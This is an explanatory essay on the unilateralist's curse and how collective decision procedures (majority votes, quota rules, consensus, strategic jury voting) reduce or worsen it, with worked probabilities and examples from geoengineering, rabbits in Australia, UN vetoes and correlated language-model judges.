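# Collective decision procedures that neutralize the unilateralist's curse

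## What the curse is and what a remedy has to do

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to be taken too often when any one of several actors can take it alone, because the actor with the highest estimate of its value decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg gave the standard account in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, and none of them is malicious. Nineteen judge that doing so would be a mistake, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for all of them.

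A unilateralist situation is one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, whatever the others think. To protect itself, the group can vote, require consensus, let one member decide, or rely on each member to infer something from the others' restraint. Comparing these methods requires a quantitative model of what goes wrong.

### The model

Each of N actors can take a particular action. Its true value V is the same whoever acts, and is positive if the action adds to the common good and negative if it detracts from it. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus an independent random error, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.

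Now suppose V is negative. An actor gets this wrong only if its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V), so the actor correctly holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. A single failure is enough for the action to happen, so the probability of wrongful action (taking an action whose true value is negative) is

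P = 1 − F(−V)^N

The running example has five powers and an action worth either −1 or +1. Each power estimates the value with an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value is −1, a single power wrongly judges it positive 15.9% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 57.8% of the time.

| Actors able to act alone | Probability of wrongful action at V = −1 |
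|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues say the probability passes 50% at four actors, which is right to within a rounding error. It keeps rising towards 1 as the group grows. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit and the action is so bad that no possible error could make it look good, as the endnotes to Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) explain.

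How bad the action is matters as much as the number of actors. With five powers, the risk falls to 10.9% at V = −2 and rises to 84.2% at V = −0.5. The curse therefore mostly leads to moderately harmful actions, and rarely to ones that nearly anyone can see are terrible. Mildly bad actions also do less damage, however. With five powers, the expected loss (damage multiplied by probability) is greatest very close to V = −1, so the running example is near the worst case.

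If the action is worth +1, each power still misjudges it 15.9% of the time, but the group misses out only if all five misjudge it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Letting each power act alone therefore secures almost all good actions, and nearly all the group's errors are bad actions that someone takes. If good and bad actions are equally common, five powers free to act alone get the outcome wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a single power, even though the four additional powers are equally competent and well-meaning.

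This risk depends heavily on the five powers making independent errors. If they all relied on the same flawed study, their errors would move together and the risk would fall towards 15.9%. The risk for real groups presumably lies between the two figures. The model also treats the action as more or less irreversible. The problem is milder where others can undo the action, though Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing it uses resources and that actors who disagree may end up in a tug-of-war.

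### Why good intentions and unbiased estimates do not help

All the actors in the model want the same thing, and their errors are symmetric, so none is biased towards optimism. The excess action comes from selection, because the highest estimate alone determines whether anyone acts. In the running example, the highest of five errors averages about +1.16. If the action is worth −1, the most optimistic power's estimate therefore averages about +0.16, a positive value that would lead it to go ahead. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth (the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem), but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it with each added actor.

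Selfishness and bias can make matters worse, but they are separate problems from the curse. A selfish actor may go ahead with something that benefits it and harms everyone else, even if its estimates are accurate. An optimistic bias can mislead even a lone actor. A pessimistic bias could happen to offset the curse for a group of a particular size, but according to the endnotes to the working paper, it no longer does so as the group grows, provided that large errors remain possible.

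The term has since been used more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a race for advanced AI in which the actors most afraid of disaster have the strongest motive to race, because each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. That problem comes from incentives to act first and could arise between two actors whose estimates contained no random error, so a remedy for either problem may not help with the other.

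Auction theorists had known the statistical effect for decades as the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971, as Thaler recounted in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). When several firms bid for the right to drill on a tract of land, the oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low. The firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the oil's value and may pay more than the tract is worth.

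The effect is easy to produce. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students in Boston, selling jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Although the students' average guess was only $5.13, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders generally made money, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where fully rational bidders would have gained $4.68. In a test similar to these, construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did only about as well as students.

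A fully rational bidder would avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than its estimate, and an actor in a unilateralist situation can likewise demand a higher estimate before it acts. But the actor has less incentive to learn this than the bidder does. An oil company that overpays bears the loss itself, whereas a country that cools the planet by mistake shares the loss with everyone, including the nineteen countries that had judged correctly.

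### The rabbits of 1859

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many settlers could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Victoria, had his family in England send him some for hunting, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Twenty-four reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. By 1865 Austin had told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year and within half a century occupied an area thirteen times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. They cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

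Genetic evidence suggests that this one shipment started the invasion. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from the Australian mainland. Of those 62, 57 belonged to a single genetic group found across the continent, and their closest British relatives came from south-west England, where Austin's family had gathered the shipment.

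The same study cites historical records of more than 90 importations of rabbits before Austin's, at least 30% of which were releases into the wild. None set off an invasion. Most of the earlier animals were domestic, whereas Austin's had wild ancestry and probably coped better with the bush. Seventy years of harmless releases gave Austin some reason to expect that his would be harmless too. The case is good evidence that one person's misjudgement can settle a matter for a whole continent, but it fits the model less well. Austin wanted sport and a reminder of home more than the common good, and the value of releasing rabbits depended on who did it and with which rabbits, which the model rules out.

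### The mirror problem

Some initiatives need everyone's cooperation, so any one actor can block them. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays in the underworld. Similarly, some treaties come into force only when every signatory has ratified them, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. National interest explains many vetoes, but governments often defend them by appealing to the common good. The United States, for example, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

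The arithmetic is the same if the action in the running example is worth +1 and any of the five powers can block it. The lowest estimate now decides the outcome. Each power wrongly thinks the action harmful 15.9% of the time, so at least one blocks it 57.8% of the time. Failing to take an action whose true value is positive is called wrongful inaction. Bostrom and colleagues count it as part of the same curse, so a remedy has to avoid it too. Giving every member a veto over a risky action prevents too much action but leads to too little.

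### What it means to lift the curse

A procedure lifts the curse if we should expect that everyone following it would remove the excess or shortfall of initiatives that the curse causes. Bostrom and colleagues base their principle of conformity, a norm against acting alone, on this definition.

This standard is weaker than it sounds. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule in which the tallest person able to undertake the initiative decides and everyone else abstains. If the tallest person is unbiased, so is the group, and the curse is gone. But the group is now only as accurate as its tallest member. In the running example, it takes a bad action 15.9% of the time and misses a good one equally often. Tossing a coin would also meet the standard if good and bad proposals were equally common, since it would approve the right number of proposals even though half of those it approved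 would be bad.

Suppose instead that the five powers report their estimates truthfully and act on the average. The average has a much smaller error, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the group goes wrong in either direction only 1.3% of the time. Both the tallest-decides rule and averaging remove the curse, but the tallest-decides rule makes twelve times as many mistakes. Procedures should therefore be judged both on whether they tilt the group towards action or inaction and on how much of the group's scattered knowledge they use.

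The definition also requires that everyone follow the procedure. That may be a reasonable assumption for a committee or a profession with shared norms. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that existing institutions often keep the curse in check without anyone having heard of it. International negotiations force governments to exchange information and estimates before they act, and a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because many later stages of testing can catch its dangers. In his view, the curse is strongest where such protections are missing: small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated activities, and new technologies. He named future AI as a case of all three.

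### Powers with no authority above them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Post-AGI powers are states, companies or AI-run organisations that have AGI and answer to no common authority. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of a deal they might make. The United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them could otherwise take everything, and they install automated systems to monitor and enforce the deal.

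Such powers could face unilateralist situations with very large stakes. According to *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, without fighting anyone, by seizing unclaimed resources in the solar system. Those resources might give it a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. The essay suggests delaying large-scale resource extraction and space settlement to keep options open.

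The most ambitious version of this delay is the long reflection, an idea from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. People would put off irreversible choices during this period. Guesses at its length range from centuries to a million years.

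The risk from the curse grows the longer restraint has to last. Suppose an irreversible step is worth −3, so bad that if five powers each considered it once, the chance that any of them would take it is less than 1%. If they reconsider it every year, with errors independent of earlier years, the chance that at least one of them takes it within a century is about 49%. That figure is too high, because a government that was wrong last year is likely to be wrong in the same way this year. Still, a single lapse in any year ends the restraint. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that irreversible change also builds up from many small, correlated local choices, and that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few catastrophes such as nuclear war.

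Procedures against the curse can draw on four things that post-AGI powers may not have. One is comparable values. In the model, the action has the same value V for everyone, so any disagreement must come from error. Bostrom and colleagues concede that in practice value is seldom a scalar that people can readily compare. Two powers that want different futures may both estimate the consequences correctly and still disagree. Averaging their answers would then be a compromise between their interests, and the result would not necessarily be closer to the truth.

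Honesty is another problem, because the 1.3% error rate above depended on truthful reports. A power that wants to go ahead has a reason to report +5 when it believes +0.5, since under a rule that averages reports, exaggerating makes approval more likely. Even sincere powers may struggle to convince one another that they are sincere, so the others may disregard an honest estimate.

Parties who shared their evidence would disagree less, but sharing can be hard to arrange and sometimes dangerous. When the proposed initiative is to release hazardous information, briefing the other parties partly carries it out. Rival powers would also have a reason to withhold evidence, since the best evidence about what an AI system can do may reveal their military position.

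Finally, a remedy has to bind those who lose the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to vote and abide by the result. The fifth also wants a vote but will go ahead regardless of the result. Domestic law can't solve this problem, because if every nation defers to its own law, the nation with the most permissive law decides for the rest. Punishment after the fact may also be impossible. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers powers that send probes to settle other star systems, and concludes that the distances require any enforcement to happen before the violation. It discusses putting a superintelligent guard on every probe at launch, which the powers would have to agree on while they could still stop one another.

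## Majority votes and other quotas

Taking a vote is the obvious way to stop the most optimistic actor from deciding for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a norm under which an actor in a unilateralist situation presses for a majority vote among those able to take the action, abides by the result and encourages the others to do the same. When they compared procedures for a group of five, majority voting yielded nearly the same payoff as if the actors had known the action's true value.

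### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority is. Suppose n people, an odd number so that there are no ties, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each picks the correct one with the same probability c, called the voter's competence. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(n − j), summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

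where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j people out of n. The theorem has two conditions: competence must be above one half, and the voters' errors must be independent. If both hold, P rises as the group grows and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up right.

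The five powers in the running example meet both conditions. Whether the action is worth −1 or +1, each power is right about the sign of its value 84.1% of the time, and three or more are wrong only 3.1% of the time. When each can act alone, the risk of wrongful action is 57.8%.

A majority approves an action exactly when the median of the five estimates is above zero, whereas under unilateral action the highest estimate decides. Adding actors moves the median closer to the truth, as in the jury theorem, but moves the highest estimate further from it, which worsens the curse. When the action is bad, a majority vote among three powers errs 6.8% of the time and one among nine only 0.7%, while the chance that at least one power would take the action rises from 40.4% to 78.9%.

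A shared bias can push the voters' competence below one half. Suppose all five powers overestimate the action's value by 1.5, on top of their independent errors. Each then approves an action worth −1 about 69% of the time, and a majority approves it 83% of the time. Majority voting amplifies the voters' tendency, so when each is wrong more often than right, the group does worse than any one of them.

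Voting also wastes information, since a power with an estimate of +0.1 counts for as much as one with an estimate of +3. Acting on the average of the five estimates uses this information, so it errs only 1.3% of the time, while even a majority vote among seven powers errs 1.5% of the time. But a vote is much harder to distort. A power that reports +5 when it believes +0.5 raises the average by 0.9, which is almost enough to get a typical action worth −1 approved. In a vote, the same power can only say yes, as it would have done anyway.

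### Quotas from one to all

Under a quota rule, the group acts if at least k of its n members approve. Simple majority is one such rule, as are unilateral action (k = 1) and consensus (k = n). In the running example, the five possible quotas perform as follows.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful action (V = −1) | Wrongful inaction (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
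| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Each increase in the quota in the table reduces wrongful actions but causes the group to miss more good ones, because under a quota of k, the kth-highest estimate determines whether the group acts. Moving from three votes to four removes about nine tenths of the wrongful actions, but the group then misses almost one good action in five.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled this trade-off in organisations whose members share a goal but make mistakes when they judge projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it, so k = 1. In a hierarchy, each level passes a project up only if it approves, so the project needs everyone's approval and k = n. A committee can set k anywhere in between. A polyarchy saves work by stopping at the first approval, and a hierarchy by stopping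 at the first rejection. In a committee, every member judges every project, but they can all do so at the same time.

Sah and Stiglitz proved that a simple majority is the best quota if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and the average value of the projects is zero. The best quota is higher if the pool of projects is worse or, other things equal, if members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones.

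That last result means a quota can partly correct a known bias. For the five powers that all overestimate by 1.5, requiring all five to approve cuts wrongful action from 83% to 16%. The group still misses only 3% of actions worth +1, because powers this optimistic rarely reject a good one. Whoever sets the quota has to know about the bias, though.

Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, found a similar pattern in firms whose managers want different things. A firm that requires unanimity behaves roughly as if it valued each option at the lowest value any manager gives it, which makes it more risk-averse. If any single manager can approve a project, the firm behaves as if it used the highest value, and it seeks out risk. The quota therefore affects how willing a group is to take risks even when nobody has made a mistake.

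### The best quota

The best quota depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose wrongful action is L times as bad as wrongful inaction, good and bad actions are equally common, and each voter has the same probability c of judging either kind correctly.

If the action is good, the probability that a particular k voters approve and the other n − k object is c^k × (1 − c)^(n − k). If it is bad, the probability of the same votes is (1 − c)^k × c^(n − k). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the odds that the action is good:

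(c / (1 − c))^(2k − n)

Acting is worthwhile if these odds are at least L. The best quota is the smallest k that meets this condition.

With five voters and c = 0.7, three approvals give odds of 2.3 to 1, four give 12.7 to 1, and five give about 69 to 1. If wrongful action is ten times as bad as wrongful inaction, the group should require four votes. If it is fifty times as bad, the group should require all five. If it is more than about 69 times as bad, even unanimous approval does not justify acting, and the group would need more accurate voters or more of them. Seven unanimous voters would give odds of 377 to 1.

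The powers in the running example are better judges, with c = 0.841, so their votes carry more weight. Three approvals justify acting if L is at most 5.3, and four justify it if L is at most about 149. The default rule, under which a single approval is enough, is the best quota only if missing a good action is at least 149 times as bad as taking a harmful one.

If good actions are rarer than bad ones, the required odds rise in proportion. When only one proposal in ten is good, the group should demand nine times the odds it would need if good and bad proposals were equally common, so with L = 1 it should act as though L were 9. Sah and Stiglitz similarly combine the losses from errors and the share of bad projects into one number. *Are qualified majority rules special?* also derives the best supermajority from the initial bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the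 group.

The formula depends on the margin of approvals over objections, 2k − n, not on the fraction of voters who approve. List (2004) examined this consequence of Condorcet's model in *On the significance of the absolute margin*. With c = 0.7 and L = 10, approval requires a margin of three votes in a group of five (4 to 1), fifteen (9 to 6) or 101 (52 to 49), so the required share of approvals falls from 80% to about 51%. A four-fifths requirement set when a treaty had five members would therefore become far too strict as others joined, provided the new members' errors were independent.

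This also means that a narrow vote is weak evidence. In the running example, a majority errs 3.1% of the time overall, but a 3–2 majority has a 15.9% chance of being wrong, the same as a single power, because the two objections cancel two of the three approvals. About nine in ten of the majority's mistakes come from 3–2 votes, so requiring a fourth vote prevents many wrongful actions.

All this assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) argues that members with a common goal have reason to do so only if the quota is already the best one. The powers would also have to agree on L beforehand, and a power that fears the action will propose a larger L than a power that hopes to carry it out.

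### Voters who share their mistakes

Independence is the harder of Condorcet's two conditions to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, common causes can still make their votes correlated. Voters may have read the same reports, learned the same methods or been misled by the same witness.

A standard model of this has voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader. Each voter adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise uses its own judgement. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, showed that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². A standard formula then converts the average correlation r into an effective number of independent voters:

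effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose each of the five powers relies half the time on the same outside assessment, which is right 84.1% of the time, just as they are. Their judgments then have a correlation of 0.25, and the five powers are equivalent to 2.5 independent voters. A majority vote errs 10.6% of the time instead of 3.1%, while the risk of wrongful action if each can act alone falls from 57.8% to 44.1%. Correlation therefore reduces the curse but also makes voting less effective against it.

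The effect on the best quota is much larger. The next table gives the highest L at which each number of approvals still justifies acting.

| Approvals out of five | Independent errors | Half of judgements copied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 149 | 6.7 |
| 5 | about 4,200 | 54 |

If wrongful action is a hundred times as bad as wrongful inaction, four independent approvals are enough to justify acting, but even five are too few if they are partly copied. A group that wrongly assumes independence will be most overconfident when everyone agrees.

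Adding voters doesn't help much here either. If the shared assessment is wrong and the powers copy it half the time, each votes correctly 42% of the time, so a larger group is more likely to get the answer wrong. Beyond five members, the majority's error rate rises again towards 15.9%, the error rate of the assessment itself. With voters this competent, this happens whenever they copy the assessment more than about 41% of the time.

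The accuracy of a vote depends on more than the average correlation. Suppose the five powers judge independently three quarters of the time and all repeat one report the rest of the time. The correlation is again 0.25 and the effective number of voters is again 2.5, but the majority errs 6.3% of the time instead of 10.6%. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses only the effective number, so it gives 7.0% for both cases. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews jury theorems for correlated votes and notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in accuracy. It also cites work by Krishna Ladha showing that negative correlation, where one group tends to be right when another is wrong, can make a majority more accurate.

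Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how severe the problem can be. Nine language models from seven developers answered questions about what one sentence implies about another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same ability. More sophisticated ways of combining the answers recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Newer models have since replaced many of these, and judging sentences differs greatly from judging geoengineering, but if powers took advice from similar AI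 systems, the errors in their votes could be correlated in the same way.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) looks for the rule with the best worst-case result when a group knows how accurate each member is but not how their errors are related. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that rule is to follow the single best source and ignore the rest. To see why, suppose in the running example that whenever any power is wrong, exactly three are. Each power still errs only 15.9% of the time, but the majority errs 26.4% of the time. Following one power keeps the error rate at 15.9% however the errors are correlated.

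That standard is very cautious, and mistakes made by exactly three powers at a time are hard to imagine in practice. Powers usually know something about where their assessments come from, and their past votes also give some evidence of whether their errors are independent. The five powers would disagree on 58% of proposals if their errors were independent, but on only 43% in the first copying example. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, propose using such a shortfall of disagreement as evidence of dependence, after allowing for easy questions, on which good judges agree anyway. By this test, a committee's members should worry more if it is nearly always unanimous on hard questions than if it often splits.

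Correlation between votes is harmless, however, when it comes from combining what the powers know rather than from copying the same mistake. If the five powers pooled all their evidence and each adopted the average estimate, their votes would be identical and the formula would count them as a single voter, but that voter would err only 1.3% of the time.

Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated this kind of pooling in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*. Each of twelve jurors started with 15 of 100 reasons for or against a defendant's guilt, and the jurors took turns at random to share one. Juries that had to keep going until everyone agreed reached the right verdict more often than those that stopped at a simple majority. This advantage of a high quota doesn't appear in Condorcet's model, because the model treats the votes as fixed before the count. But it depends on jurors sharing their reasons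 honestly and always taking in what they hear, and rival powers may do neither.

### Who gets a vote

Under Bostrom and colleagues' norm, those able to take the action get a vote. They defend this mainly on practical grounds, because such a group is often easy to identify. They also raise several objections and leave the matter open.

One objection is moral. Suppose three actors could carry out a project that two of them favour, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful. A 2–1 vote would satisfy the norm, but it seems wrong to ignore everyone else.

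Another problem is that the ability to act may depend on the judgement in question. Some states may have decided years earlier that an action was a bad idea and so never developed the means to carry it out. Suppose twenty states consider an action whose true value is −1, and only those that think it beneficial build the technology. On average about three will do so. Those three would vote unanimously in favour, even though the other seventeen had correctly judged the action harmful. The curse would have moved from the decision to act to the decision to acquire the capability. The distortion is smaller for technologies that states develop for other reasons, such as aircraft that could also spray aerosols.

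Giving a vote to everyone affected would fix both problems, but it would bring in voters who may know less. Having more voters can partly make up for this. About 85 voters who are each right 60% of the time are as reliable as the five powers, as long as their errors are independent. Millions of citizens who follow the same news are unlikely to make independent errors. They may also vote on whether the action would benefit them personally rather than whether it serves the common good.

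A compromise would be to admit only voters who pass a test of competence, whether or not they could take the action themselves, but it is difficult to decide who passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher David Estlund that nobody can identify the more competent voters beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest. This objection would be hard to overcome between states, because a state's rivals would see any test it proposed as a way of excluding them.

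Finally, there is a case for excluding actors who will not abide by the result, like the fifth nation in Bostrom and colleagues' geoengineering example. The other four are giving up some of their freedom to decide, and it seems unfair for the fifth to influence them without doing the same. Excluding it might also give nations a reason to commit themselves.

Giving the fifth nation a vote does not affect accuracy if the quota stays at three approvals. If the fifth nation favours the project, the project goes ahead whether or not that nation has a vote. If it is opposed, the project needs three approvals from the other four either way. In the running example, the risk of wrongful action is 17.0% with or without the fifth nation's vote, compared with 3.1% if all five abide by the result.

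## Consensus requirements

Requiring every power to approve an action reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic power then decides for everyone. In the running example, the rate of wrongful action falls to 0.01%, but the group blocks 57.8% of good actions, and larger groups block an even greater share.

Compared with a majority vote among the five, consensus therefore prevents about 3 wrongful actions for every 100 bad proposals but adds about 55 wrongful inactions for every 100 good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, consensus beats a majority vote only when wrongful action is at least 18 times as bad as wrongful inaction. Even then, requiring four approvals is better than consensus until the ratio reaches 149. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, likewise found that unanimity suits small juries, while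 large ones do better without it.

### When the blocking is worth it

The ratio can be very high if the harm is permanent and the benefit can wait. Waiting does little harm if the group can vote again. Suppose the five powers vote once a year, with fresh and independent errors each time. An action worth +1 wins approval in 42% of votes, so the chance that it is still blocked after five years is only 6.5%. An action worth −1 has about a 0.05% chance of being approved in that time. Given time, consensus can therefore avoid most errors of both kinds. But if a power blocks an action because of an error that stays the same from year to year, the action stays blocked.

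Requiring consensus does much worse when the status quo is dangerous. Suppose a good action would remove a 2% annual risk of disaster. If members make new, independent errors of judgment each year, requiring consensus delays the action by 1.4 years on average, which adds nearly 3 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If their errors persist, there is a 57.8% chance that the danger remains indefinitely. A 2% annual risk adds up to about 50% over 35 years.

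Often the same proposal is risky both to adopt and to delay. Bostrom and colleagues give gene drives as an example of a technology prone to the curse. A gene drive passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, and could make wild mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. If a drive damaged an ecosystem, it might be impossible to recall, which is a reason to require consensus. But malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so delaying a drive that works could also lead to many deaths.

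What happens if the powers fail to agree also matters. Suppose they are already releasing aerosols to cool the planet, and the releases do more harm than good. If stopping requires consensus, any one power that still believes in the programme can keep it running, which recreates the unilateralist's curse. To prevent this, the powers would have to agree that the programme ends unless all of them vote to renew it.

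The veto in the United Nations Security Council is a version of the consensus rule. It applies to all decisions except procedural ones. A permanent member can abstain instead of vetoing, which lets a resolution pass if nine of the fifteen members vote for it.

The harm from delay varies across Bostrom and colleagues' examples of vetoes. In the early years of the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union often vetoed applications to join the United Nations. This frustrated the applicants, but they could apply again. Russia and China later vetoed resolutions on the conflict in Syria, where people were dying while the Council did nothing. It is hard to know whether those resolutions would have helped, but if so, the delay did great harm.

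These vetoes don't look much like the random errors in the model. Random errors would be spread about evenly over the five permanent members, and a good resolution that failed once would have a 42% chance of passing the next time. Instead, particular members have repeatedly blocked resolutions on the same subject, as the United States has done with criticism of Israel. This suggests lasting differences in interests or beliefs, which voting again does little to remove.

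### Why a doubter might approve

So far, each power has voted according to its own estimate. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a consensus rule gives people a reason to vote differently. They were writing about criminal juries, where convicting corresponds to acting, and convicting an innocent person to acting wrongly.

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent can change the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. But if all the others vote to convict, they presumably have evidence of guilt, and their combined evidence should outweigh one juror's doubt. So the juror votes to convict. Feddersen, in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), describes this as delegating the decision to the group. However, other doubters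 can reason the same way, and then their votes to convict are not evidence of guilt.

Suppose six voters must all approve an action before it is taken. Good and bad actions are equally common, the two kinds of error are equally bad, and each voter receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If everyone voted according to their own signal, a doubter, meaning a voter with an unfavourable signal, would be decisive only when the other five signals were favourable. The odds would then be about 30 to 1 that the action was good, so the doubter should approve. But if all doubters approved, the other votes would carry no information, and each doubter should follow their own signal and object. In equilibrium, where no voter can do better by voting differently, doubters approve some of the time.

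Let s be the probability that a doubter approves, and assume that everyone with a favourable signal approves. Each voter then approves a good action with probability 0.7 + 0.3s and a bad one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. A doubter is willing to vote either way only if good and bad actions are equally likely in the decisive case:

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)^5 = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)^5

The left side is the probability that, if the action is good, this voter receives an unfavourable signal and the other five approve. The right side is the same probability for a bad action. The solution is s = 0.65, so about 65% of voters with an unfavourable signal approve. All six voters then approve a bad action with probability (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65)^6, or about 19%.

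| Six voters with 70% accurate signals | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (four of six), honest votes | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| Consensus, honest votes | 0.07% | 88.2% |
| Consensus, strategic votes | 18.6% | 48.5% |

Strategic voting makes a consensus requirement less likely to block good actions, but it makes bad actions more than twice as likely as under majority rule. In a group of three, though, consensus would still be safer, with a wrongful action rate of 14% against 22% for majority rule. As the group grows, the rate rises towards 23% under consensus and falls towards zero under majority rule.

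Voters do better with graded estimates than with yes-or-no signals. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, extended the argument to graded signals, like the estimates of the five powers. In equilibrium, each voter approves if its estimate is above some cutoff. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff for the five powers under consensus is about −1.14, so a power objects only if its estimate is lower. Wrongful action then happens 5.3% of the time and wrongful inaction 7.8%. Both rates are higher than the 3.1% under majority vote, but wrongful inaction is far less common than under honest voting, where it happens 57.8% of the time. A power with mild doubts could follow such a rule by abstaining, as permanent members of the Security Council can.

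Duggan and Martinelli concluded that in large groups errors disappear under every quota except unanimity. Their conclusion about unanimity holds only if there is a limit on how strongly a single estimate can point to harm. The normally distributed errors in the running example have no such limit, and with twenty powers the two error rates fall to 1.8% and 3.6%.

The incentive to vote against one's own judgement also depends on whether consensus is the right rule for the group. If four powers honestly approve, the odds are 791 to 1 that the action is good. A fifth power whose estimate is just below zero should therefore approve too if wrongful action and wrongful inaction are equally bad. If wrongful action is 791 times as bad, the fifth power should object, and honest voting is an equilibrium. Consensus is the best quota when this ratio is between 149 and about 4,200. A group that adopts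 consensus because it faces an extreme and permanent harm therefore has much less to fear from strategic voting than one that adopts it out of habit.

### What happened in the laboratory

Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the model was "not a claim about how people actually reason". Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put people in groups of three or six, gave each person a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and had the groups decide by majority or by unanimity. Some groups first held a straw poll, a non-binding vote whose result everyone saw.

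Many people did vote against their own signals. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and reports that, under unanimity, 36% of doubters voted to convict in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. Doubters voted to convict more often in the larger groups, as the theory predicts, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

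The theory was less accurate about verdicts. Groups of six that needed a unanimous vote to convict did so wrongly in 3% of cases with an innocent defendant, while the theory predicted 19%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

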